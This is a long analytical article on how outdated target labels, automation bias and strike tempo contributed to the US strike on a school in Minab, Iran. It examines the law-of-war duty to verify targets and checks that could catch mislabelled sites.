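An imagery specialist has to confirm that the building still stands at the recorded coordinates, and it does. A lawyer has to advise whether a force may attack a naval store and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The estimate in the file is almost none, so the lawyer sees no objection. The commander has to judge whether losing the store would hurt the enemy's fleet enough to justify a missile, which it would if the building were a store.

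All three reviewers did their own tasks properly, but each started by assuming that the building was a naval store, so none looked for evidence of it. The file now contains three approvals, which a later reader could easily mistake for three confirmations of the label.

Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that AI is only as good as the data it can draw on, and that the same is true of humans. An experienced officer who reads the clinic's file has no more information about the clinic than the software that displayed it.

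### Experiments on following advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without checking it against other evidence. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment that produced this bias. Participants looked at scanning results for several people and named the one they thought was a terrorist. Almost nobody who saw only the scans chose person C. Among those also told that an AI had picked C, 35 per cent did, making C the most common answer. One participant explained that "artificial intelligence does not lie".

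*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a more military task and a much larger sample of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

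Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 19 per cent for people least familiar with AI, rose to 29 per cent as familiarity grew, then fell to 22 per cent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. However, changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice could be right. Participants also had good reason to want help, because in five practice rounds without a time limit they averaged 2.65 correct answers, barely above the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

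For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful viewer could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group.

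These percentages understate the risk because they include the many trials in which the AI's advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong AI advice, and adjusted for differences such as age and sex, they estimated that cadets replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 8.3 per cent of trials, and the public in 18.2 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and they conclude that people distrust algorithms more often than they overtrust them. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high. The number of trials is almost exactly the number expected if they had counted every easy round with AI advice, which would include rounds where people kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

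The cadets paid more attention to an adviser's reputation than to whether it was a machine. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. The difference between AI and human advisers was not statistically significant. Reviewers who behaved like these cadets might defer to an official target database because it was official, even if no AI was involved.

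*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, found something close to the opposite of automation bias among Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 participants, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

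This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine's advice, but it is less reassuring about wrong labels. Preferring human intelligence doesn't help if a human analyst entered the outdated label. And if planners have mistaken a school for a naval building, their estimate of collateral damage will be low, so the caution that participants showed when many civilians were at risk might be absent when the target is actually a school.

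Australian trainee officers seem to have ignored software labels in one experiment. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 2024) describes how 81 trainees watched short videos of a person approaching friendly troops with an object such as a rifle, camera or phone, and decided whether to shoot. Some videos had labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a significant difference. In one set of videos, the trainees made far more mistakes when the person held a camera than when he held a rifle, meaning they chose to shoot people who posed no threat. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the labels.

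*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Their trust in AI depended on considerations such as its purpose, precision and degree of human control, so they did not claim to trust it blindly. But a survey of attitudes can't show whether the officers would notice a wrong label in a long list.

### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

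Together, the military studies are evidence against the common claim that soldiers rubber-stamp whatever a machine proposes. They are much weaker evidence about how often reviewers in a targeting cell, the team that prepares strikes, would catch a misclassified building.

Participants in the aircraft and video experiments had the decisive evidence in front of them, since they could compare a wing with a diagram or look at what a person was holding. Dobos and colleagues had also warned the trainees that labels might be wrong. A reviewer looking at a roof and a function code usually cannot tell from them whether the label is right, and may have to search another system to find out.

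About half of the recommendations in the aircraft experiments were wrong, whereas a good target database might be right 99 times in 100. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers who have checked hundreds of correct entries have little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

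Targeting staff work in teams, but most of these experiments tested people one at a time. Colleagues might correct each other's mistakes, but this isn't certain. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes a test in which flight crews given wrong automated cues made the wrong choice more often than crews with a paper checklist, and talked less with each other before deciding.

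Taking the software away may not restore a reviewer's independent judgement. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they lost its help. An analyst who has spent months with a system's labels might therefore be a poor choice to check them manually.

Accidents have happened both when people relied on a wrong automated identification and when they rejected a correct one. Horowitz and Kahn mention two Patriot missile accidents in 2003 that killed three people, partly because the system misidentified aircraft and the established practice was to leave it on its automated settings. These accidents show that an organisation can build too much trust into its procedures, even if none of its operators is especially gullible. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According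 to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

### When the system gives no warning

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake with an automated system. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows a wrong recommendation, such as a message that a clinic is a naval store. In an error of omission, the reviewer fails to act because the system gave no alert. The Pentagon inquiry's account of Minab describes an error of omission, since some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

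How much the absence of a warning should reassure an officer depends on what the system checks. If the system flags 80 per cent of outdated records and rarely flags good ones, the absence of a warning reduces the odds that a record is outdated to about a fifth of what they were. If it doesn't look for outdated records, the absence of a warning leaves the odds unchanged. The officer sees the same screen in both cases and can tell them apart only by knowing how the software works.

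Errors of omission are also harder to study. Kahn and colleagues say they couldn't measure them, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. Dobos and colleagues included videos without labels, but nobody told the trainees that a missing label meant the software had found nothing suspicious. A proper test would give targeting staff a set of files, some with outdated records, and a warning system that failed to flag some of the outdated records. The researchers would count how many of the unflagged ones the staff found, and how many a group without the warning system found.

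Staff may also never consider the correct answer. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes a commander who sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the recommended one from a commander who never sees the alternatives. For example, a list of naval targets offers a choice between a pier, a fuel tank and a storehouse, without including the possibility that the storehouse is a clinic.

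### Time pressure and quotas

Lyngaas reports that General Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor at Central Command, said the command had built a system that could attack more than a thousand targets a day. At a thousand a day, a single officer who approved every target would have 86 seconds for each. The average rate over the campaign was lower. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

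Even at half an hour each, checking those 340 targets would take only 21 or 22 people one eight-hour shift, so the shortage of time partly results from a decision about staffing.

When time is short, staff are likely to drop slow, optional checks such as vetting by outside agencies. An analyst can compare a set of coordinates with the database in seconds, but may need hours to establish who uses a building. Staff will still do the quick check in a rush, but, as in Belgrade, it tests only whether somebody copied the entry correctly. *The Sound of Explosions Did Not Stop*, a report by Human Rights Activists in Iran with Airwars and the Center for Civilians in Conflict, adds that a very high tempo leaves less time to learn from one strike before the next.

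The experiments provide little evidence of how strong the effect is. Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds increased switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points, but those rounds combined less time with a more obscured picture, so the effect of each is unclear. Laboratory experiments also don't reproduce the conditions of reviewing targets for twelve hours.

A quota can lead to more wrong labels even if everyone has enough time, because filling it can mean accepting weaker evidence. Suppose analysts have 1,000 candidate targets. The evidence is strong for the best 600, with 1 per cent of labels wrong, and weaker for the other 400, with 10 per cent wrong. If a commander wants 600 targets, about 6 will be wrong. Raising the number to 1,000 brings the total to about 46, nearly eight times as many errors for two-thirds more targets. The Israeli officer who said the threshold was lower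 on days when targets ran out was describing this kind of trade-off.

A quota also creates extra work when an analyst questions a target. Besides taking the target off the list, somebody has to find a replacement before the deadline, and the replacement may be worse.

Shereshevsky argues that armies once had to leave some lawful targets alone because they lacked the time to find them, and that fast software removes this restraint. His argument is theoretical and concerns correctly labelled targets. It seems to apply at least as well to doubtful ones, which an army would naturally leave out if it could strike only a few targets.

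### Could faster software leave more time for checking?

Targeting officers used to spend much of their day on clerical work, and the best argument for the software is that it could free up that time. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that staff used to move information by hand between eight or nine systems. If Maven does this for them, they could use that time to find out who uses each building. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* makes a similar point, that AI could "in a perfect world" leave people more time for questions such as compliance with the law of war.

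The argument is sound in principle, and banning such software would not by itself make anyone check more carefully. Whether it holds in practice depends on how commanders use the time the software saves. Kurilla said that data analytics and AI had allowed the US military to increase its number of strikes dramatically. This suggests that much of the saved time went into striking more targets, though it doesn't show that the time spent on each one fell.

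A military could use its own records to find out whether the software left staff more time to check targets. Maven's logs might record how many minutes staff spent on a target's identity before and after the system arrived, and whether they opened recent images or only the summary. The military could also count the candidates that reviewers sent back because they doubted the site's function. If that number rose along with the number of targets, the software probably did leave more time for checking. If reviewers approved three times as many targets and sent back no more than before, either the records had become much better or the reviews had become weaker, and an audit of approved targets would show which. No such figures appear to be public.

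### Why the error can survive the strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn in their manual that a wrong label carries over into the damage assessment. At Minab, analysts could truthfully report a hit on the intended target, and a commander who judged the targeting process by its hits would count the strike as a success.

In the US system, the first two stages of a damage assessment cover basic questions, such as whether the strike hit and damaged its intended target. Sources told Cohen that staff completed both stages for Minab within a week, and that the results indicated the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence to determine what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. The Pentagon had not requested this stage by early July 2026, four months after the strike, which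 the sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

A US official told Cohen that the Pentagon wanted an investigation by somebody with no connection to the agencies involved in the strike, and intended it to replace the third stage. This explanation has some merit, because the DIA manages the target database and would have been examining an error in its own system. One of Cohen's sources replied that the two reviews could have run at the same time, and that the DIA's findings could have served as evidence in the investigation.

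The sources suspected another motive. In 2025, a third-stage DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The finding reached the press, and the agency's director later lost his job. One source said senior leaders did not want a repeat. The source is anonymous and describing other people's motives, so the claim deserves some caution. Whatever the reason, the usual reviewers did not examine the strike in depth while US forces were still choosing targets in Iran.

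Most wrong labels would attract far less attention than the one at Minab. If a missile destroys a civilian warehouse at night and nobody dies, no journalist may report it and no one may complain. The analysts then record a destroyed military store, and nobody has a reason to look for similar errors in neighbouring records.

To review a report of deaths, somebody has to match the place in the report with a strike in the military's log, which raises the same problems with names as choosing a target. A reviewer whose search misses a variant spelling, such as "Niloofar" for "Niloufar", could conclude that no strike took place there. The log may also identify a site only by coordinates or by its military label. If relatives report an attack on a school, a search for the school won't find a strike logged under "naval facility".

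### The missing error rate

Nobody outside the militaries can say how often planners misclassified sites in Iran. By 21 March 2026 the US military had reported striking 8,000 targets, and Airwars had documented at least 130 incidents of civilian harm. Dividing the incidents by the targets gives 1.6 per cent, but this is a very poor estimate of the misclassification rate.

The true rate could be well above or below 1.6 per cent. The 130 incidents include Israeli strikes, while the 8,000 targets are American, and neither country has reported systematically who carried out which attack. Some of the incidents were presumably collateral damage or misses. Other incidents may be missing from the count because internet traffic in Iran had fallen to about 1 per cent of its normal level. The count also leaves out any misclassified building whose destruction hurt nobody.

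Counts of damaged buildings also don't show why each building was damaged. Human Rights Activists in Iran verified damage to 44 schools and 60 hospitals or medical centres by 23 March. These numbers show that the harm was widespread, but they don't separate schools that planners mistook for barracks from schools whose windows broke when a barracks next door was destroyed.

Older figures are no better. The Pentagon counted 30 cases after the 1999 war in Yugoslavia but left almost half of them unexplained, and the 10 per cent error rate for Lavender concerned people rather than buildings. Counting the errors that involved AI would be even harder. According to Human Rights Activists in Iran, a US military spokesperson has said that the use of AI in targeting may not be traceable afterwards.

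Misclassification happens, it can go undetected through several reviews, and one case can kill more than a hundred children. A military could find out how common it is by drawing a random sample of struck targets and asking people who had not worked on them to establish each building's use from images and other evidence that predate the strike. If they checked 300 targets and found no errors, the military could be about 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 per cent. The sample would have to include strikes that nobody had complained about, and the reviewers would have to work without seeing the original label.

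## The legal duty to verify a target

An army can misclassify a building without breaking the law of war, and not every violation of that law is a crime. Lawyers have to establish what the attackers knew, what they could have found out and what they did about any doubts.

### Three rules

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Article 52(2) defines a military objective in two parts. The object must contribute to military action through its "nature, location, purpose or use", and destroying it must offer a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A fortress is military by nature, and a school is military by use while troops are firing from it. "Purpose" means intended future use, as when an army is about to turn a hotel into a headquarters. Because of the words "ruling at the time", the object must meet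 both parts of the test when it is attacked.

Under Article 52(3), an attacker who is unsure whether a school, a house or another normally civilian object is contributing to military action must presume that it is not. Evidence can overcome this presumption. The rule helps only if somebody has a doubt, and a planner who opens a file on a "naval facility" may never learn that there is a school there.

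Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, however confident they feel. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

"Feasible" is usually understood as practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. When Britain and Canada ratified the treaty, they declared that commanders have to base their decisions on the information "reasonably available" to them at the time. This standard protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but it covers information that was easy to get even if nobody looked for it. A school's public website would count as reasonably available, while a secret order to move troops out of a building the night before an attack probably would not.

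### Who has to follow them

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain, Germany, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. The treaty therefore doesn't bind any of the three main parties to the Iran war, but they are still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as legally binding.

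Just Security treats the definition in Article 52(2) and the duty to verify in Article 57 as customary international law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reached the same conclusion in a 2005 study of customary law. The United States accepts the definition but reads it more broadly than most states do, to include objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports.

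The presumption in Article 52(3) is more contested. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon told Congress that the presumption was not customary law, and objected that it moved the burden of establishing a building's use from the defender to the attacker. According to the ICRC study, Israel believed the presumption applies only when a commander has significant doubt, not when there is a slight chance of a mistake.

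Early editions of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, the main statement of its legal views, also held that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status. The Pentagon rewrote the passage in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. Under both versions, commanders are expected to decide in good faith on the information they have.

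The revised paragraph was apparently still in the Pentagon's manual in 2026, since Just Security cited it after the Minab strike as authority for presuming that schools are civilian. This evidence is indirect, and the Pentagon can change the manual without congressional approval.

The new wording might not have saved the school. The function code in the target record was information indicating a military objective, which on paper was enough to displace the presumption of civilian status. The school's protection would then have depended mostly on the duty to verify.

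Just Security describes the basic obligation as objective, so an attack on a building that is in fact civilian violates it even if the mistake was honest. The United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful is enough. That test still depends on what the planners did to verify the target, because a sincere belief based on a record nobody checked may not be reasonable.

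### Names, bases and old records under these rules

A building's name can be evidence that it is military by nature, location, purpose or use, but the name doesn't make it so. In the invented city, 36 per cent of the places with "police" in their names were not police facilities, and it is hard to see how an attacker could have no doubt about such a site. However, the law sets no percentage threshold for doubt, and on the Israeli view a commander would have to judge whether the doubt was significant.

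Some names should make a planner doubt that a site is a military target. "Police Park" includes the word "park", and parks are normally used by civilians, so a planner who reads the whole name already has a reason to apply the presumption of civilian use.

In Article 52(2), "location" covers places whose position matters militarily, such as a mountain pass or a bridgehead. A clinic contributes nothing to military action by standing beside a barracks, so its position can't make it a target, although it may expose the clinic to lawful collateral damage in an attack on the barracks.

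Being inside a base's fence is much better evidence that a building is military than being near the base, because a navy usually controls what happens on its own land. The evidence is weaker if the building has its own wall and public gate. An analyst who sees these has reason to doubt the old boundary, even without knowing what the building is for.

An old record can establish how a building was used when somebody last examined it. To rely on that record when judging "the circumstances ruling at the time", a planner needs some reason to think that the use has not changed. The type of structure may be reason enough for a missile silo, but not for an ordinary building at the edge of a base. A missed review date should create doubt, and so should a newer photograph that conflicts with the description.

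Neither the treaty nor customary law sets a maximum age for intelligence. Just Security argues that "everything feasible" requires at least reasonably current data, and that this standard is hard to reconcile with using years-old data on a fixed site whose conversion was visible in unclassified images. That seems right for Minab, but the argument would be harder to make for a building that changed hands a month before an attack and looked the same from above.

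### Police stations

In the invented city, the attacking force treated all 400 police facilities as military objectives. Even if software had identified every facility correctly, that would not have established that attacking them was lawful.

Police are normally civilians under the law of war, as Amnesty International's *Deadly US-Israeli strikes on densely populated Tehran neighbourhoods must be independently investigated* (2026) explains. They lose that status if a state incorporates them into its armed forces, or while they take a direct part in hostilities. Iran's police are part of its broader armed forces structure. Amnesty therefore accepts that Iranian police stations may have been military objectives, particularly if they were contributing to military operations when they were attacked.

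That last condition matters because Article 52(2) applies to each building separately. A function code for "police" doesn't distinguish a command post that directs armed units from an office that handles traffic fines, though the command post would pass the test much more easily.

Even when a police station passes the test, the attacker must still choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, give an effective warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The strike on the Niloufar police station came at about 9 p.m., when the cafés around the square were open. Amnesty verified damage up to about 100 metres away. It found no effective advance warning before any of the three Tehran attacks it examined, and concluded that they may amount to war crimes.

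An attacker might reply that a warning would have emptied the station as well as the cafés. That could justify giving no warning, but it is a less convincing defence of the timing of the attack or the size of the weapon.

In the Resalat district, the likely target was a facility of the Basij militia. According to Amnesty, a separate strike probably hit Number 12, a residential building about 50 metres from the facility's gate, killing 12 members of one family. To justify aiming a second weapon at the flats, the attacker would need evidence about the flats themselves, even if it had labelled the militia's building correctly.

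### Negligence, recklessness and intent

A state can breach the duty to verify a target through carelessness alone, but to convict a person of a war crime, a prosecutor has to prove that person's state of mind.

| State of mind | Meaning | What it might have been at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Missing a risk that a careful person would have noticed | An officer assumes the record is current and doesn't check |
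| Recklessness | Knowing of a serious risk and taking it without good reason | An officer learns that the site may no longer be military and approves it anyway |
| Intent | Meaning to hit a civilian building, or knowing that it is one | An officer knows the building is a school and orders the strike |

Lawyers broadly agree that negligence is too little for a war crime and that intent is enough. They disagree about recklessness.

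Just Security argued in the weeks after the strike that the planners had probably breached the duty to verify but not committed a war crime. It relied mainly on the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). The statute makes it a crime to attack civilian objects "intentionally", and it generally requires both intent and knowledge for a conviction. Planners who believed they were attacking a naval building did not intend to attack a school.

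According to the analysis, it is also doubtful that commanders could be liable for their subordinates' acts unless they knew of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. That is the statute's test for civilian superiors. The test for military commanders is lower, since it is enough that they "should have known". But this form of liability requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, so the lower test doesn't remove the problem of intent.

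Just Security considered Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, which punishes dereliction of duty, a more realistic basis for prosecution. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty to check or update the data, knew or should have known about that duty, and was at least negligent in failing to perform it. Article 92 covers only people in uniform, so it wouldn't apply to a civilian analyst or a defence secretary.

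Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that the attack may still have been criminal if recklessness led to it. The Irish Centre for Human Rights' *Education under attack during conflict* (2026) calls the strike a war crime if it was intentional, and adds that recklessness "has been considered an appropriate standard".

There is precedent for that view. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. The judges held that "wilful" attacks on civilians include reckless ones but not merely negligent ones. They were interpreting Additional Protocol I, while Just Security was applying the Rome Statute, so the two sides rely partly on different texts. The Galić case also concerned a long campaign against a city's population, so it is weaker authority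 for a single strike by people who thought they had found a naval building.

### The UN mission's findings

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran is a group of three experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council to investigate Iran's treatment of protesters. In September 2026 it reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime in two strikes on 28 February, at the Minab school and at the sports hall and homes in Lamerd. Its investigators interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, videos and munitions analysis, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). They reported at least 156 deaths at Minab, fewer than the 168 that Iranian state media gave.

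The mission concluded that the attackers had aimed at the school, and it ruled out a stray missile or collateral damage, YAC News reports. It counted seven detonation points across the school and the naval base, with two hits on the school a short time apart. It also found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian, and saw no evidence of military use.

The UN mission concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond negligence", according to the Los Angeles Times. The mission based this on the United States not having updated the school's entry in the targeting databases or confirmed that the building was a military objective. It also found that the United States directed the strikes at the school while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to the Business Times'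 *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that Israel had committed the war crime of "intentionally directing attacks against a civilian object" in its 2025 air strikes on Tehran's Evin prison, Daily Maverick reported. For Minab and Lamerd, the mission instead found that the United States had launched indiscriminate attacks. It therefore did not accuse the United States of deliberately attacking a building that it knew to be a school.

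Additional Protocol I treats any attack "not directed at a specific military objective" as indiscriminate. The term usually describes firing at random or treating a whole town as one target, rather than hitting the building the planners had chosen. But a school is not a military objective. Read literally, the definition would make every mistaken attack on a civilian building indiscriminate, and only the attacker's state of mind would separate a crime from an accident. The Rome Statute contains no separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, although the ICRC's study lists one under customary law. A defence lawyer would very likely challenge both the label and the standard of recklessness.

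"Reasonable grounds to believe" is also a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The mission can investigate but can't bring charges. National courts or the ICC could use its findings. But neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the ICC, and a referral by the UN Security Council would face an American veto. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction for these events, but that would also expose its own officials to investigation.

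### The American response

The Pentagon declined to comment on the report and said its own investigation was still under way. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said "we do not give credibility to findings in this report" and accused the Human Rights Council of anti-American and antisemitic bias, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Central Command has separately denied carrying out the Lamerd strike.

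The charge of bias is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report, most of which seems to concern Iran. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) summarises the mission's finding that Iranian authorities committed crimes against humanity, including murder and torture, while suppressing protests. The mission had no access to American records, however. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that its investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

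A senior official told the Los Angeles Times that "the United States does not target civilians". President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose. Even if both statements are true, they don't answer the mission's allegation of recklessness. To rebut it, the United States would have to show what its planners did to check the site, or that they had no reason to think a check was necessary.

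### What the warnings change

Just Security published its analysis before CNN's sources described the messages telling senior officers that the target intelligence was years old and needed fresh vetting. On the facts known at the time, the planners looked careless at worst. Commanders who received the messages and went ahead would have knowingly taken a risk, which is much closer to recklessness. The mission's finding of awareness also needs evidence that somebody knew the database entry might be wrong, because failing to update it would otherwise show only negligence.

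The warnings strengthen the case on the duty to verify even more, because commanders had learned from them which further precaution to take. Lack of time is a weak excuse when the attacker chose the date and the targeted building couldn't move. Surprise had real military value on the first day of a war, but a brief look at recent images would not have given it away.

A criminal case would depend largely on what the messages contained. As described, they concerned the age of the intelligence behind the list and didn't mention a school. A commander who attacks 1,000 listed targets knowing that 1 per cent of the labels are wrong can be almost certain of hitting a civilian site somewhere, but the chance for any particular target is only one in a hundred. A defence lawyer would say that a one-in-a-hundred chance of hitting the Minab school was not a "substantial risk". A prosecutor could reply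 that even a small risk is unjustifiable if a few minutes' work would remove it and the building might be full of people. Courts have not settled how to apply recklessness to a list of targets.

A message attached to the Minab entry itself would be far more damaging, especially if it mentioned a change of use. An officer who read the 2019 analyst's observation that the building looked like a school, and still approved the strike, would nearly have the knowledge that even the Rome Statute requires. By all accounts, that observation never reached the commanders.

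In finding that the United States was "aware" of the risk, the mission treated it as a single actor. That is normal in deciding a state's responsibility, but a criminal court can't combine an analyst's knowledge with a commander's decision. It would need one person who knew of the risk and had the power to stop the strike. The Pentagon's interviews and targeting software logs should show who received the warnings, who dismissed them and what was on the screen at the time. A dereliction charge would require less, because a service member who had a duty to act on a vetting request and carelessly ignored it could be guilty without suspecting that the building was a school.

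## Checks that can catch a wrong label

The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it doesn't prescribe particular checks. The most familiar check is the no-strike list, and two attacks show why it isn't enough. A US aircraft fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 even though the hospital was on the list, and US aircraft bombed a mosque at al-Jinah, Syria, in 2017 that wasn't listed.

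### The hospital in Kunduz

Early on 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship attacked a trauma centre run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). The crew was supposed to attack a Taliban-held compound about 400 metres away. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz*, MSF had given several US officials the correct coordinates, and staff had properly entered them in the no-strike database.

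The crew had no ready access to that database. Connecticut Public (2015) reported that commanders had sent the gunship out for a different emergency and then diverted it, so the crew missed the standard briefing, which would have covered the hospital's location and protected status. A computer fault also left them unable to send video, email or electronic messages. They believed they were under missile attack, so they moved to an orbit eight miles from the target, where their aiming was less accurate. The coordinates they had been given now pointed the aircraft's sensors at an open field, so they searched nearby for a building that matched the description from the ground and chose the hospital.

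The mistake was closer to a location error. The planners had chosen a real Taliban position, so nobody had misclassified the hospital in a target file. The coordinates were correct, but the crew trusted the description instead.

The crew's headquarters could also have caught the error. That November, General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said the crew had sent the building's coordinates to their headquarters about a minute before firing. The headquarters had the no-strike list, and the coordinates matched the hospital's, but nobody noticed. A simple program could have compared them in less than a second.

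The gunship opened fire at about 2:08 a.m., and staff of Doctors Without Borders (MSF) began calling US officials at about 2:19. Their message had to pass through several levels of command, and the firing did not stop until about 2:38. After the military released its report, MSF was still asking how the description of the intended target had matched the hospital, and which forces on the ground could see that target. Central Command's summary states only that the two buildings generally fitted the same description.

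### The mosque at al-Jinah

On the evening of 16 March 2017 about 300 people had gathered at the Omar ibn al-Khattab mosque for religious lectures and night prayers, according to Human Rights Watch. The US attack killed at least 38 people and destroyed the mosque's service section. The military said it had targeted an al-Qaeda meeting.

Brigadier General Paul Bontrager of Central Command presented the official findings to reporters that June. Oakford (2017) quotes him as saying that none of the buildings was on the no-strike list as a "Category 1" facility, the class that staff must evaluate carefully before a strike. Bontrager called this a "preventable error". The officer who approved the attack didn't know that the complex had any religious purpose or that a smaller, older mosque stood next to it. However, US officials had said after the strike that they had deliberately avoided the older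 mosque.

Part of the explanation was a gap in the rules, which did not require staff to list unfinished buildings. Investigators described the buildings as a future mosque and a future school that were still under construction. Local people told Human Rights Watch that builders had started work in 2013 and stopped for lack of money. Bellingcat's *The Al-Jinah Mosque Complex Bombing* (2017) found old satellite images consistent with that starting date. The complex therefore looked unfinished for years while people prayed there, children took religious classes upstairs and the imam lived on site.

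The official casualty count is hard to accept. Bontrager said the strike had killed about two dozen men at the al-Qaeda meeting and one civilian, probably a child. But his investigators had spoken to no local witnesses, while Human Rights Watch had interviewed 14 people with close knowledge of the attack. Rescue workers recovered 38 bodies and published 28 names, including those of five children. Forensic Architecture's *Airstrikes on the al-Jinah Mosque* (2017), an independent reconstruction, also describes a crowded place of worship. Militants may still have been present, but the military has not identified any.

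Bontrager added that listing the mosque would have led to a closer review, but that the strike would still have been permitted because of who was inside.

### Coordinates from aid groups and the digital emblem

Aid groups try to get their sites onto no-strike lists by sending coordinates to the armed forces, either directly or through the United Nations. This can catch a wrong label or a wrong position if the information reaches the person about to fire. In April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza, although the charity had coordinated its movements with the army. The army's inquiry found that details of the plan had not reached the officers who ordered the strikes.

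Notification also depends on the attacker wanting to avoid the site. In 2020 a UN inquiry into attacks in north-west Syria found it highly probable that the Syrian government or its allies had struck several places on the UN's notification list. Russia withdrew from that arrangement the same year. These schemes are voluntary and mostly cover aid groups and hospitals. An ordinary school like the one in Minab usually has nobody to send in its coordinates.

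The International Committee of the Red Cross is developing a digital version of its protective emblem, a piece of signed data that would be attached to the computers of hospitals and aid groups. Anyone about to attack a network could check the signature and see that the system was protected. An international Red Cross conference encouraged the work in October 2024, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has taken up the subject. A finished standard and a treaty rule giving the emblem legal force do not yet appear to exist.

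The project is mainly about cyberattacks, so it would do little to prevent missile strikes. Schools also have no general right to use the Red Cross emblem. A similar signal could in principle mark protected buildings, but targeting software would have to check for it. In Kunduz, US forces hit a hospital after nobody compared its coordinates with those on the no-strike list.

### Expiry dates with a hard stop

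US commands already have to set a date by which they will update the intelligence on a target. Software can enforce that date by showing a warning or by refusing to assign a weapon until somebody enters new, dated evidence of what the building is used for. A busy officer can dismiss a warning, as commanders reportedly did with more general warnings before Minab.

The second kind, a hard stop, would catch labels that were right when an analyst entered them. How soon a label should expire depends on how fast that kind of fact changes. A rough rule is

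maximum age = acceptable share of wrong labels / share that go wrong per year

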